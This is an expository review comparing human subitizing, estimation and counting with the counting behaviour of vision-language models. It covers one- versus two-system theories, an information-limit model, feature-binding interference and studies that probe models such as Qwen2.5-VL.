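# Subitizing and AI Counting: Whether Small and Large Counts Fail in Different Ways

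## What subitizing, estimation and counting are, and what separate failure regimes would look like

Subitizing is naming the number of objects in a small set, up to about four, quickly and almost without error, without counting them one by one. Someone who glances at three crackers on a table knows at once that there are three. For larger sets, people can estimate or count. Estimation is quick but approximate, and its errors grow with the number of objects. A person looking into a half-full cinema may say "about eighty" and be off by fifteen. Serial counting means attending to each object once, one at a time, and keeping a running total. It can give an exact answer for a set of any size, but it takes time. Psychologists call the number of objects in a set, as a property people perceive, its numerosity.

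AI systems that answer questions about pictures also do better on small sets than on large ones. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as exact on small sets but prone to estimating larger ones, much like children who have not yet mastered counting. This similarity suggests that the systems might have two failure regimes, meaning two ranges of counts, each with its own pattern of error and its own cause. Whether they do depends on what qualifies as a separate regime, and human measurements are the starting point for defining one.

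### How people judge number

The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons published the first measurements in 1871. *Jevons’es Data* (Shawcross, 2015) reproduces his method and table. Jevons threw black beans towards a shallow white box, immediately guessed how many had landed in it, and then counted them. He never made a mistake with three or four beans. With five he was wrong about 5% of the time, which surprised him. Six beans landed in the box 147 times, and he guessed five on 7 of those throws and seven on 20. The average size of his errors grew roughly in proportion to how far the number exceeded four and a half.

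The word "subitizing" came much later, in 1949, when E. L. Kaufman and colleagues coined it from the Latin *subitus*, meaning sudden. A Dr Coulter suggested the term to them, according to *Over-Specification of Small Cardinalities in Referential Communication*. They used it to distinguish the immediate grasp of small sets from estimation.

Response times show the division most plainly. *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (Gosling, Demeyere and Dowker, 2023) cites earlier work in which each extra object adds roughly 50 to 80 milliseconds to a person's response time within the small range, and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond about four objects. At those rates, going from one object to four adds at most a quarter of a second, and going from four to twelve adds two seconds or more. *Task-irrelevant spatial dividers facilitate counting and numerosity estimation* (Li, Nakashima and Yokosawa,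 2018) gives a slightly lower figure for large sets, 200 to 300 milliseconds per object, and notes that an adult reciting numbers aloud as fast as possible needs about that long for each number. The steep part of the curve therefore looks like serial counting. Subitizing also takes some time per object, since response times rise slightly even within the small range.

Published estimates of where the slope changes differ more than the figure "four" suggests. Gosling and colleagues list limits of six (Kaufman's group), four (Trick and Pylyshyn) and three (Mandler and Shebo), and adopt three for their own experiment. Some of the disagreement may come from how the limit is calculated. *Aging and Visual Counting* fitted two straight lines to the response times and took their intersection as the limit, which gave 3.4 dots for the younger group. *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, by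 Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, fitted an S-shaped curve and took its steepest point, which gave 4.38. The participants also differed, so the method does not explain the whole gap. But two straight lines will meet at a corner even when fitted to a curve that steepens gradually, so a fitted corner is weak evidence that the slope changes abruptly.

When a display vanishes too quickly for counting, people estimate the number of objects. The spread of their estimates grows roughly in proportion to that number, a pattern known as Weber's law. Dividing the spread by the number gives the Weber fraction, *w*, which stays constant if the law holds. A person with a *w* of 0.2 will typically miss by about 2 when there are 10 objects and by about 10 when there are 50. In *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*, Burr, Turi and Anobile (2010) flashed dots for 130 milliseconds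 and found a spread of zero for three dots and 0.66 for six, which gives a *w* of 0.66 ÷ 6 = 0.11 for six dots.

How well people's estimates appear to follow Weber's law depends on whether their spread is divided by the average answer or the true number. In *Similarly oriented objects appear more numerous*, the spread rose from 2.1 for 10 items to 4.8 for 32, while its ratio to the average answer held steady near 0.19. But people shown 32 items answered 25 on average. Dividing by the true number lowers the ratio at 32 to 0.15, so the same data appear to fit the law less well. Anyone computing a Weber fraction for an AI model that undercounts large sets faces the same choice. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reopened the question of whether the law holds even for two of the standard human data sets, and it is best treated as an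 approximation.

### How a model arrives at a number, and how a test scores it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers describing its contents. A connector then converts these lists into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In Qwen3-VL, a widely studied open model, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The image tokens enter the language model's input like the tokens of any word, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says of the preceding Qwen generation, and the language model produces its reply one token at a time. The newer Qwen3.5 models train on text and images together from the start but keep this basic design, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). The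 design has no dedicated counter, and the model produces "seven" by the same process as any other word. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, divide the process into three stages at which a count can go wrong: representing the objects as separate things (individuation), representing how many there are, and turning that quantity into a number word (the readout).

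To test counting, Jia and colleagues drew a main set of synthetic pictures showing black discs on a white square, at eighteen counts from 1 to 60, in regular, random and clustered layouts, with four pictures of each kind. The prompt was to count the discs and reply with a single line containing a whole number. The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that equal the true count, and an answer that the scoring program cannot read as a number is marked wrong. The researchers also use the accuracy at each count to derive an exact-counting range, R80, which is the largest count up to which fitted accuracy stays at or above 80%.

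Drawing the pictures takes more care, because other visual properties can change with number. If every object has the same size, twenty objects cover twice the area of ten, and a model could judge number from area alone. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one set of pictures in which the objects shrink as their number rises, keeping the total area fixed, and another in which they become more crowded within a boundary of roughly fixed length. The counts run from 1 to 100.

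Exact-match accuracy doesn't show how far off wrong answers are, or in which direction. If a picture holds 20 objects, a model that always answers 19 and a model whose answers scatter between 5 and 60 without ever hitting 20 both score zero. Burr and colleagues argue that human error rates have the same problem, because they mix up bias (a consistent lean in one direction) with imprecision (scatter) and omit the size of the error. Researchers therefore also report the absolute error, which is 1 for the answer 19, and the direction of the error, which is negative for an undercount. Fu and colleagues add a normalised error, the absolute error divided by the true count. Answering 19 for 20 gives a normalised error of 0.05, while answering 3 for 4 gives 0.25, although both answers are one short.

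Response time, the best measure in humans, has no exact counterpart in AI models. A model that replies with a number straight away does the same amount of computation for three dots as for thirty in a picture of the same size. In models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer, the length of that reasoning is a closer equivalent because it can vary. Jia and colleagues found a median of 480 reasoning tokens per answer for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 3,146 when the picture held 150 dots. But most of the evidence on AI counting consists of right and wrong answers.

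### What "separate failure regimes" could mean

The phrase could make any of three claims, and they are not equally strong.

The weakest claim concerns only accuracy. It is that exact-match accuracy stays near 100% up to about four objects and then drops sharply, at about the same count for any model and picture. A drop at three objects in one model and at thirty in another would be evidence against it.

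A stronger claim is that the *kind* of error changes at that point. Estimation errors scatter around the true number, more widely as the number grows. Serial counting produces different errors, because the counter skips an object or counts one twice. A model might also give the same few answers whatever the picture shows. If the rare mistakes on three objects and the common mistakes on thirty were the same kind and differed only in size, this claim would be false even if accuracy dropped abruptly at exactly four.

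The strongest claim is that errors on small and large counts have different causes, so damaging or repairing performance in one range can leave the other unchanged. If this is true, a developer who fixes large counts has no reason to expect small ones to improve, and a perfect score on sets of up to four is little evidence that a model can count.

A single process can produce excellent small counts and poor large ones, but loose talk about "subitizing" in AI models often treats that pattern as evidence of two processes. Revkin and colleagues explain that one process would be enough if every number of items, small or large, produced a noisy internal value and the person named the nearest number. The values for one and two are far apart relative to the noise, so they hardly overlap and the person nearly always answers correctly. The values for seven and eight overlap heavily, so the person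 often confuses them.

Simple arithmetic shows how far this goes. Take an estimator with no bias, whose answers have a bell-shaped spread of *w* times the true number *n*, rounded to the nearest whole number. An answer is exactly right when the estimate lands within half a unit of *n*, which happens with probability

P(exact) = 2Φ(1 / (2*wn*)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two values of *w* give these accuracies:

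| True number | Exact answers, *w* = 0.10 | Exact answers, *w* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 79% | 99% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% |
| 8 | 47% | 79% |
| 10 | 38% | 68% |
| 20 | 20% | 38% |

With a *w* of 0.10, accuracy crosses 80% just below four. A tester who tried only 2, 4, 10 and 20 objects would see strong performance up to about four and a collapse after it, and might well report a subitizing limit, though the estimator has one mechanism and one source of error throughout. Halving *w* doubles the count at which accuracy reaches any given level. (Human values of *w* are often nearer 0.2, which would make people worse at three and four than they are. That mismatch is part of a long dispute over whether people have one number system or two.)

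The curve in the table bends gently, but even a sharp break would not necessarily show a change in mechanism. Pang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on pictures of Go boards holding no more than 49 black stones, and taught its language component to count characters in text up to 99. On pictures, its accuracy was perfect up to 49 stones and fell to zero at 50, which is not a special number for vision but is just past the largest count in the training pictures. A commercial model whose training images mostly came with captions about one, two or three things could break near four for the same reason, and we could not identify that cause from the accuracy curve. We also could not tell from the curve whether crowding caused the break, if the test pictures got denser as the counts rose.

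Likewise, a smooth curve does not rule out separate mechanisms. Two mechanisms with overlapping ranges can together produce a smooth curve, and averaging over models that each break at a different count will smooth out the breaks.

Showing that errors on small and large counts have different causes requires an intervention, and the direction of its effect matters. Suppose a change to a model raises its accuracy on thirty objects and leaves its accuracy on three at 100%. That proves little, because accuracy on three had no room to rise. A change that harms only large counts is also weak evidence, because the harder task usually suffers first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain-injured patients. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, notes that some patients are much worse at subtraction than at addition. That might only mean that subtraction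 is harder, but difficulty alone cannot explain another patient who was much worse at addition. For counting, the informative result is therefore an intervention that harms accuracy on small sets but not on large ones.

Burr and colleagues showed people between one and eight dots for a fifth of a second, with a group of coloured squares in the middle of the screen. When participants could ignore the squares, they named two or three dots almost perfectly, and their Weber fraction for five to seven dots was around 0.15. When they had to judge the squares closely, their Weber fraction for five to seven dots barely changed, but their precision on the small sets fell until it was about as poor as on the large ones.

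## Whether people have two number systems or one

The prediction that AI models will fail differently on small and large sets is based on the idea from psychology that people use an exact system for up to about four objects and a separate, approximate one for larger sets. Psychologists have disputed this idea for decades. If people have only one system, a human-like drop in a model's accuracy near four is no reason to expect two causes of error.

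### Pointers to a few objects

Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, explained subitizing as a by-product of the way people see objects. In their theory, an early stage of vision picks out a few objects as separate things and attaches a pointer to each, before the person attends to any of them. The pointers all work at once, but there are only three or four. Someone looking at three cups uses three pointers and only has to match them to a number word. Seven cups are more than the pointers can cover, so the person has to count them one by one. In later experiments that fit the theory, people subitized only when they could pick out the objects without attention, and telling them in advance where to look made little difference for small sets but more for sets they had to count.

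The simplest one-system alternative is that subitizing is just estimation at its most precise. Revkin and colleagues tested this. Under Weber's law, the difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends only on their ratio, so 10 and 20 should be as easy to tell apart as 1 and 2. If subitizing is estimation, naming 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 should be exactly as hard as naming 1 to 8, and people who know that only tens will appear should "subitize" 10 to 40.

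Eighteen adults did both tasks. A flickering mask followed the dots and participants had one second to answer, so they could not count. People have practised using small number words all their lives, so the researchers showed labelled examples before each block, gave feedback after every answer and discarded the early blocks as training.

Participants still made errors on 51% of trials with tens, compared with 21% for 1 to 8 dots. They almost never erred on one to four dots, but errors were common even at 20 and 30. The spread of answers divided by the average answer was 0.23 for tens and 0.05 for the small numbers. This ratio rose abruptly between four and five dots, but not between 40 and 50. *Different reaction times for subitizing, estimation, and texture* cites a similar result from a simpler task by Choo and Franconeri (2014), who found that people compare two objects with three much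 faster and more accurately than 20 with 30.

These results rule out a single estimator that obeys Weber's law at every number, but not a single system that is unusually precise for small numbers. Revkin and colleagues concede this, though they argue that such a system is hard to distinguish from subitizing.

They also found that participants who were better at judging which of two large arrays had more dots gave more precise answers for 5 to 7 dots and for 20 to 70, but not for 2 to 4. A person's subitizing limit was unrelated to their Weber fraction (a correlation of −0.03). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the limits hardly varied across the 17 people (a standard deviation of 0.25 dots).

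### Small sets without full attention

Burr and colleagues found that people lost their precision on small sets when distracted by judging coloured squares, and also when distracted by a letter task. In the letter task, they flashed twelve letters one after another, one of them yellow, followed by a cloud of one to eight dots. Participants named the yellow letter and then the number of dots. For a few tenths of a second after spotting a target like the yellow letter, people have little attention to spare, which psychologists call the attentional blink. When the dots appeared during the blink, Weber fractions for two to four dots rose from almost zero to between 10% and 15%. Weber fractions for five to seven dots were already about that high and hardly changed. Only three people took part in this experiment and four in the one with squares, but they all showed much the same pattern.

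Burr and colleagues concluded that estimation works on sets of every size, and that an additional mechanism, which needs attention, makes it more precise for up to about four objects. This is still a two-system theory, but the systems overlap on small sets instead of each covering a separate range. It also conflicts with part of Trick and Pylyshyn's account, in which the pointers operate before attention does.

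Not every attention study agrees. In *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) also gave people a demanding second task, and found that it hurt their judgements of both small and large sets. They took this as support for a single mechanism that demands attention. The choice of score may explain some of the disagreement. Vetter and colleagues describe their results in terms of accuracy, and Burr and colleagues warn that plotting their own data as error rates makes attention appear to matter more for large numbers, even though the spread of answers for those numbers barely changes.

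Adding a second group of objects can disrupt subitizing. In *Subitizing, unlike estimation, does not process sets in parallel*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed 13 people dots in one or more colours for half a second and asked for the number in a single colour. With only one colour present, the spread of answers for one to four dots was below 4% of the true number. With other colours present, it rose to between 15% and 43%, even when participants knew beforehand which colour to report, and the spread grew with the number of dots, as Weber's law predicts. For sets of 6 to 28 dots, a second colour had little effect on their precision. Participants could still subitize a mixed-colour display when asked for the total, so the difficulty lay in separating one group from another rather than in the variety of colours.

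Four years later the same laboratory removed the need to remember several groups. In *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 16 people judged which of two groups contained more dots. When the groups appeared one after the other, people made no errors comparing one to four dots, whatever the ratio. When both groups appeared together, errors with these small sets increased as the ratio approached one, just as they did for 6 to 32 dots. People who handled small sets efficiently in the simultaneous task also tended to handle large sets efficiently (a correlation of 0.76). In the sequential task the correlation was 0.36 and not statistically significant, which the researchers took as a sign of separate mechanisms. Sixteen participants are too few to support that conclusion, and the researchers' own Bayesian analysis gave a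 value of 0.74, which by their criteria is not clear evidence for or against a correlation.

Small and large sets also differ in timing. Melcher, Huber-Huber and Wutz (2020), in *Enumerating the forest before the trees*, hid X-shaped targets among random lines and controlled how soon the targets became distinguishable. People needed about 100 to 150 milliseconds to reach their usual limit of three or four separate objects, but could estimate six or more within 50 milliseconds. Estimation can therefore begin before subitizing reaches its limit, and it may supply the first answer for sets of any size.

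### Number neurons and clinical cases

Some neurons respond most strongly to a particular number of objects. A neuron that responds most to seven also fires for six and eight, though less. Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded such neurons in 17 epilepsy patients, who had fine electrodes in the temporal lobe in preparation for surgery. The patients saw dots for half a second and then reported whether the number was odd or even. They made almost no mistakes with up to four dots, but beyond four they made more mistakes as the number of dots grew.

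*Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things better than large numbers* (University of Bonn, 2023) reports that the neurons for small numbers were more selective than those for large numbers. When a neuron for three fired, it inhibited the neurons for two and four. The researchers found no such inhibition among the neurons for five, six or eight. Greater selectivity alone would not show that there are two systems, since any system that is exact on small numbers must represent them more precisely somewhere. The inhibition is better evidence because it operates only on small numbers. But it acts between number neurons, so the finding fits one system with an extra mechanism for small numbers about as well as it fits two systems.

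Fu, Dolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Electrophysiological Signatures of Numerosity Encoding in a Delayed Match-to-Sample Task*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 28 people who had to remember a number of dots for one second. Activity towards the back of the head varied with number in different ways for small and large sets, and the pattern for small sets resembled the one seen when people hold objects in visual memory. They also review earlier evidence that people with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with mathematics, estimate poorly but subitize normally, while people with Down syndrome have trouble subitizing but not estimating. As with the arithmetic patients that Dowker describes, task difficulty can't explain opposite impairments. The evidence comes from separate studies, though, and the review cites conflicting findings on dyscalculia.

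### Response times without a corner

Much of the early support for two systems came from response times, which appeared to rise more steeply beyond about four objects. Balakrishnan and Ashby (1991), in *Is subitizing a unique numerical ability?*, were the first to test this pattern statistically. They showed 18 people a row of one to seven coloured blocks for a fifth of a second. Because the blocks were in a row, participants could not recognise the number from a familiar shape such as a triangle or square.

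They then fitted two models to the times for two to six blocks. One consisted of two straight lines meeting at four. The other was a single exponential curve, in which each extra block multiplies the response time by the same factor. Both came close, but neither matched the observed times. The times mostly lay above the straight lines at their ends and below them in the middle, as happens when straight lines are fitted to a curve that keeps getting steeper. In one of the four line fits, though, most participants showed the reverse. The exponential curve did not steepen enough.

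Older data follow the same pattern. In a 1950 experiment that Balakrishnan and Ashby reanalysed, response time rose by 50 milliseconds from two objects to three, 160 from three to four, 260 from four to five, and 380 from five to six. If response times followed two straight lines, one for small counts and one for large, the increases would take only two values, with a single jump between them.

Balakrishnan and Ashby found no statistically reliable change of process in sets of up to six, and suggested that fast performance on small sets reflects a general limit on how many items people can handle at once. Their result does not exclude two systems. If a person's subitizing limit is three on some trials and five on others, averaging over trials will make an abrupt change in response times look gradual. Balakrishnan and Ashby pointed out that allowing for this variation adds so many adjustable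 quantities to a model that response times like theirs can't test it.

### Deriving both patterns from limited information

A theory published in 2020 obtains near-perfect small counts and approximate large ones from one system, without assuming Weber's law or a switch at four. Its starting point is how often people need each number. Most everyday decisions involve few objects, and the frequency of number words suggests that need falls with the square of the number:

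P(*n*) ∝ 1/*n*²

People therefore need to represent seven about one forty-ninth as often as one.

Now let Q(*k*|*n*) be the probability that a person perceives *k* objects when *n* are present. The theory asks which Q makes the average squared error as small as possible, when each number counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

average error = Σₙ P(*n*) Σₖ Q(*k*|*n*) (*n* − *k*)²

With unlimited resources the answer is trivial, since the best system perceives every number exactly. The theory adds a limit on information. Before looking, a person already expects small numbers more than large ones, in line with P. Looking changes those expectations, and a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the size of the change in bits. The theory requires that

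D(Q(·|*n*) ‖ P) ≤ min(B, R*t*)

Here *t* is the viewing time, R is the rate at which the person takes in information, and B is a ceiling that more time cannot raise. Becoming certain that there are *n* objects takes log₂(1/P(*n*)) bits, so rare numbers cost more than common ones. If need follows 1/*n*² exactly, the costs are these:

| Objects | Share of occasions | Bits for an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
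| 1 | 61% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2% | 5.4 |
| 6 | 2% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 7.4 |

A person limited to 4.2 bits of information has enough for an exact answer with three objects and very nearly enough with four. An exact answer for ten objects would take far more, so the best use of the available bits is to give an answer that is probably close.

The mathematics also gives the form of the approximate answers. The Q that minimises error within the limit is

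Q(*k*|*n*) ∝ P(*k*) exp(−P(*n*)(*n* − *k*)² / λₙ)

where λₙ takes whatever value keeps the information within the limit. The exponential part is a bell curve centred on the true number, with a variance of λₙ/2P(*n*). Since P(*n*) shrinks with the square of *n*, the spread grows in proportion to *n*, as Weber's law says, provided λₙ changes little from one number to the next. The factor P(*k*) pulls answers towards common numbers, which are small ones, so the theory also predicts that people will undercount large sets.

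Four preregistered online experiments tested the theory, each with 100 participants after the ten least accurate were excluded. People saw between 1 and 15 dots, followed by a mask. Three experiments varied the viewing time from 40 to 640 milliseconds, and the fourth varied the contrast. In the first experiment, the fitted rate was 48.6 bits per second and the ceiling was 4.2 bits, so participants would reach the ceiling after about 90 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds they would have only 1.9 bits, too few to represent even two dots exactly. As predicted, people made errors even on small sets at the shortest times, and undercounting decreased as viewing time increased. The theory fitted the data much better than Weber's law alone, and it also outperformed a version of Weber's law in which precision improves with time.

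Those comparisons are the weak point of the evidence. Weber's law at every number is the position that Revkin and colleagues had already rejected, and the experiments did not include a fitted two-system model. Several results from the two-system side are also awkward for the theory:

- A single ceiling sets both a person's subitizing limit and the precision of their estimates, so the two should rise and fall together. Revkin and colleagues found no such link. Their participants' limits were very similar, however, while the fitted ceilings in the online experiment corresponded to limits between two and nearly six.
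- Taking away information should make large estimates less precise as well as small ones. Vetter and colleagues found losses in both ranges, but Burr and colleagues found them almost entirely in small sets.
- Undercounting should shrink with longer viewing. In the experiment by Melcher and colleagues it grew, for sets of 11 to 35. Their masking method was different, which may be why.

The theory's prediction for the test with tens depends on where P comes from. If lifelong experience fixes it, ten requires 7.4 bits however much training people receive, and errors at 20 and 30 are expected. But if people can adopt new expectations during an experiment, a set of tens has the same pattern of relative frequencies as 1 to 8, and the two tasks should again be equally easy. Revkin's data fit the theory only if an hour or two of practice does little to change what people expect.

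Later work, including a 2024 version, extended the theory from number to memory for locations. In the extended model, an observer assigns a probability to every possible arrangement of objects, and the probability of "three" is the sum over all arrangements that contain three. More capacity then improves both memory for locations and the precision of estimates. People see more objects when the objects share an orientation. Under the original theory, this follows naturally because regular displays take less information to represent. Critics who study how arrangement affects perceived number reply that no existing model, including both versions of this one, explains the illusion adequately.

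### One network with three settings

Verma and Sengupta (2023), in *Emergence of behavioral phenomena and adaptation effects in human numerosity decoder*, reproduced the division between small and large numbers in a simulated network of 64 neurons. Each neuron excites itself and inhibits all the others. The activity *x*ᵢ of neuron *i* changes according to

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −λ*x*ᵢ + αF(*x*ᵢ) − β Σ F(*x*ⱼ) + *I*ᵢ + noise

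where the sum runs over the other neurons, λ is here a rate of decay, α is the strength of self-excitation, β the strength of inhibition, and F a function that levels off as activity rises. To present seven objects, the researchers briefly fed an input *I* to seven neurons. They let the network settle and took its average activity as the signal for number.

That signal is useful only where it rises steadily with the number of objects, and that range depends on β. Stronger inhibition suits smaller sets. Verma and Sengupta looked for the fewest settings that would cover numbers up to 50 and found three, which handle 1 to 4, 5 to 17, and 21 to 50. They did not build the boundary at four into the network. This link between strong inhibition and small numbers also agrees with the recordings from the epilepsy patients, in which only the neurons for small numbers inhibited their neighbours.

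The result shows less than the phrase "one system" suggests. The researchers tried 15 strengths of inhibition and selected three themselves, rather than training the network to learn them, and then proposed a mechanism that could choose among the three according to the input. The network also receives objects already separated, each as one active unit on a grid, so it can't show how people or machines pick objects out of a picture, which is the step that Trick and Pylyshyn's pointers are meant to explain.

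### What each view predicts for a machine

Vision-language models are not designed with a fixed number of the object pointers that Trick and Pylyshyn attribute to human vision, so their theory gives no reason to expect a limit of four in these models. A model that developed something equivalent during training could have a limit of two or of twenty. If a model had only an estimator, it should be about as accurate on 1 to 8 items as on 10 to 80 in tens, unlike Revkin's participants.

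The information theory applies to machines more directly, because it requires only a limited capacity and a world in which small numbers are common. The changeover from exact to approximate answers should occur at higher counts as capacity grows, and should also depend on the training data. If every count from 1 to 50 were equally common in that data, P would be constant, and the formula would give roughly the same spread at every count, with no special advantage for small sets. The theory's assumption of squared error may not carry over, however. Squared error penalises a near miss only slightly, whereas standard language-model training rewards only the probability of the correct token. If seven is correct, such training gives "six" no more direct credit than "sixty".

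The views also imply different effects of damage. Disabling a pointer mechanism should reduce precision on small sets to the level of estimation and leave large sets unaffected, while reducing the information available to a single limited system should harm both. Verma and Sengupta's network complicates this test because it would misjudge small sets but handle large ones normally if its inhibition stayed at the setting for large sets. A model that fails only on small sets could therefore have a distinct cause of error for them but no separate component for counting them.

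## The case that AI models share the human limit of about four

A group of researchers based largely at Princeton argues that any system flexible enough to represent new objects, whether a brain or an artificial network, will struggle to handle more than a few at once. If they are right, we should expect a human-like limit in machines even without built-in pointers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly describes vision-language models as having a "subitizing limit" like that of people who have to look quickly, and attributes both limits to the same kind of interference.

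### Why shared features would limit the number of objects

Suppose a system has to represent shapes in ten colours and ten forms. It could have a separate code for every combination, which researchers call a conjunctive scheme. That takes 100 codes, and nothing the system learns about red squares helps it with red circles. It could instead combine ten codes for colours with ten for forms, which researchers call a compositional scheme. It then needs only 20 codes, and can represent a red pentagon the first time one appears.

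Compositional codes become ambiguous as soon as there are two objects. A green square and a red circle activate the same codes as a green circle and a red square: green, red, square and circle. The system needs another way to record which colour belongs with which shape, and this is called the binding problem. When people are hurried or distracted, they sometimes report a red square that was not there, an error called an illusory conjunction. They can avoid these errors by attending to one object at a time.

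Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that vision-language models have compositional codes but no good way of processing objects one at a time. On this view, a model is like a person who only ever gets a glance. Under this proposal, the models' mistakes are also evidence that their codes are compositional, because a system with a separate code for every combination of features would have no features to mix up.

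Later work supports the claim about codes. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL images of single letters in four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its internal representations of them were. Letters that shared only a colour or only a shape had moderately similar representations, as expected from compositional codes. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with an idealised compositional pattern and at 0.63 with a conjunctive one. When the model had to find a target letter among others, its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This is fairly direct evidence of interference, though in searching rather than counting.

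*No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, applies the theory to number. The researchers simulated a memory network that stores associations between positions and numbers. The network adds up the position codes of the objects in a display one by one and links each running sum to the matching number code. It then receives the whole display as a cue, settles into a stable state, and outputs the number whose code is nearest to that state. Because the position codes overlap, the stored associations become harder to tell apart as the number of objects grows. The network is almost perfect up to three objects and gets worse from there. It also does better on 1 to 8 than on 10 to 80 in tens, as Revkin's participants did. The researchers emphasise that a single system produces all of these results.

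A rough calculation shows why interference could build up so quickly. A set of *n* objects contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three objects make 3 pairs and ten make 45. If each pair has a chance *c* of confusion, and a single confusion spoils the count, then

P(exact) = (1 − *c*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

With *c* at 2%, accuracy is 89% for four objects, 74% for six and 40% for ten. With *c* at 1%, it is 94%, 86% and 64%. Real interference is surely messier, but in this calculation the count at which accuracy becomes poor depends on how confusable the objects are, and the cause of error is the same at three objects as at ten. People would still have two regimes, because they can switch to attending to objects one by one when a glance is not enough. A model that can't make that switch would have the same cause of error at every count, even if its accuracy curve looked human.

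### Campbell and colleagues' counting experiment

Campbell and colleagues showed models pictures of 1 to 20 objects, some as flat shapes and some as three-dimensional scenes. The objects in a picture either had the same colour and shape, were all different in colour only, were all different in shape only, or were all different in both. The main results combine those from GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. An open model, LLaVA-1.5, performed much worse.

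Accuracy was very high for one to five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when the objects differed in both colour and shape, lowest when they were identical, and in between for the intermediate conditions. Image-generating models showed a similar limit when asked to draw a given number of things. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the experiment is evidence about 2024 models, not current ones. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on answering questions about satellite images, still cites the experiment for the claim that vision-language models fail beyond a few objects.

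Evidence for interference also comes from tasks other than counting. In one, the models had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added, up to around fifty. The number of objects alone was not the problem, because accuracy stayed perfect when the target was the only green thing in the picture, regardless of how many red circles surrounded it. In another task, models had to list the colour and shape of every object, and they made more errors when the objects shared more features. GPT-4V's accuracy at judging how two objects were related also rose from 80% to 91% when the objects were put in separate pictures. These results make a good case that the 2024 models made binding errors, but it is less clear whether those errors explain how the models count.

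One difficulty is that identical objects were the hardest to count, even though they can't produce an illusory conjunction. In a picture of eight black circles, swapping the colours of two changes nothing. Campbell and colleagues attribute the poor counting to overlap between representations, because objects that differ more share fewer resources and interfere less. With identical circles, the interference would have to be between their positions, which is a different failure from attaching the wrong colour to a shape.

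The prompt suggests another explanation, because it told the models to describe each object before giving the total, which meant going through the objects one at a time. A model can keep its place more easily in a list such as "red star, blue heart, green cloud" than in "black circle, black circle, black circle", because each description identifies a different object. Variety may therefore have helped the models keep track of which objects they had listed, without making the objects easier to see. The prompt also weakens the comparison with people who see the objects only at a glance, since they don't have time to list them.

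The effect of variety is also evidence against a fixed number of slots. If a model had five slots, each holding one object, a sixth object would overflow them whatever its colour. The interference theory predicts a limit that varies with the picture, and Campbell and colleagues do not claim that there are slots. But this variation makes the match with the human limit less impressive, because different pictures would have given a different limit. They also put the human limit somewhere between four and six, a wide range that makes a match easier to get.

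Variety does not seem to help people in the same way. Watson and Maylor (2006) found that people subitized displays of mixed red and green items no less efficiently than displays in one colour. They suggested that subitizing uses a map of where objects are, without information about what they are. *Involuntary Entry Into Consciousness From the Activation of Sets* timed how soon a count came to mind involuntarily. For two to five objects, it took 1.35 seconds when they shared a colour and 1.42 seconds when they did not. For six to ten, it took 2.12 and 2.25 seconds. Colour had no reliable effect in either range. These experiments mixed colours less thoroughly than Campbell's, and they measured speed or efficiency rather than the accuracy of a long written answer. Still, if human subitizing ignores colour and the models' performance depended on it, the similar limits may have different causes.

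Variety also does not help every model. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed three open models pictures of 1 to 10 black dots, or the same numbers of coloured polygons with three to six sides, and asked for only the number. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 76% of the dot pictures but only 54% of the polygon pictures, and Qwen3-VL on 73% and 70%. Only LLaVA-1.5 did better on the polygons, with 33% against 24%. The polygons were also larger than the dots and did not sit on a grid, so variety was not the only difference. On photorealistic pictures of cats, cars and people, all three models did at least as well as on the dots and polygons, except that Qwen2.5-VL was slightly better on dots. LLaVA-1.5 reached 54% on the photorealistic pictures. Che and colleagues attribute this pattern to the models' training data, which presumably contain fewer pictures of plain dots than of cats.

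### Separate clusters for one to four dots

Che and colleagues make the newer case for a human-like limit, based on both the models' answers and what happens inside them. Because models often don't give an exact number for a crowded picture, the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL that a picture contained K objects and asked for yes or no, repeating this with K from 0 to 100. The values of K that got a "yes" formed a band around the model's estimate. The band was narrow and stable for a few clearly visible umbrellas, but wide for harder pictures, with answers that flipped back and forth between neighbouring values. For pictures of dense crowds and flocks, the researchers replaced K with phrases such as "tens of" and "hundreds of", and the model could still identify the order of magnitude.

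The method is useful because it reveals uncertainty that a single answer would hide, but it is weak evidence of subitizing. The objects in the hard pictures were blurred, crowded or partly hidden as well as numerous, and Weber's law predicts a band that widens with number even if a single estimator handles both small and large counts.

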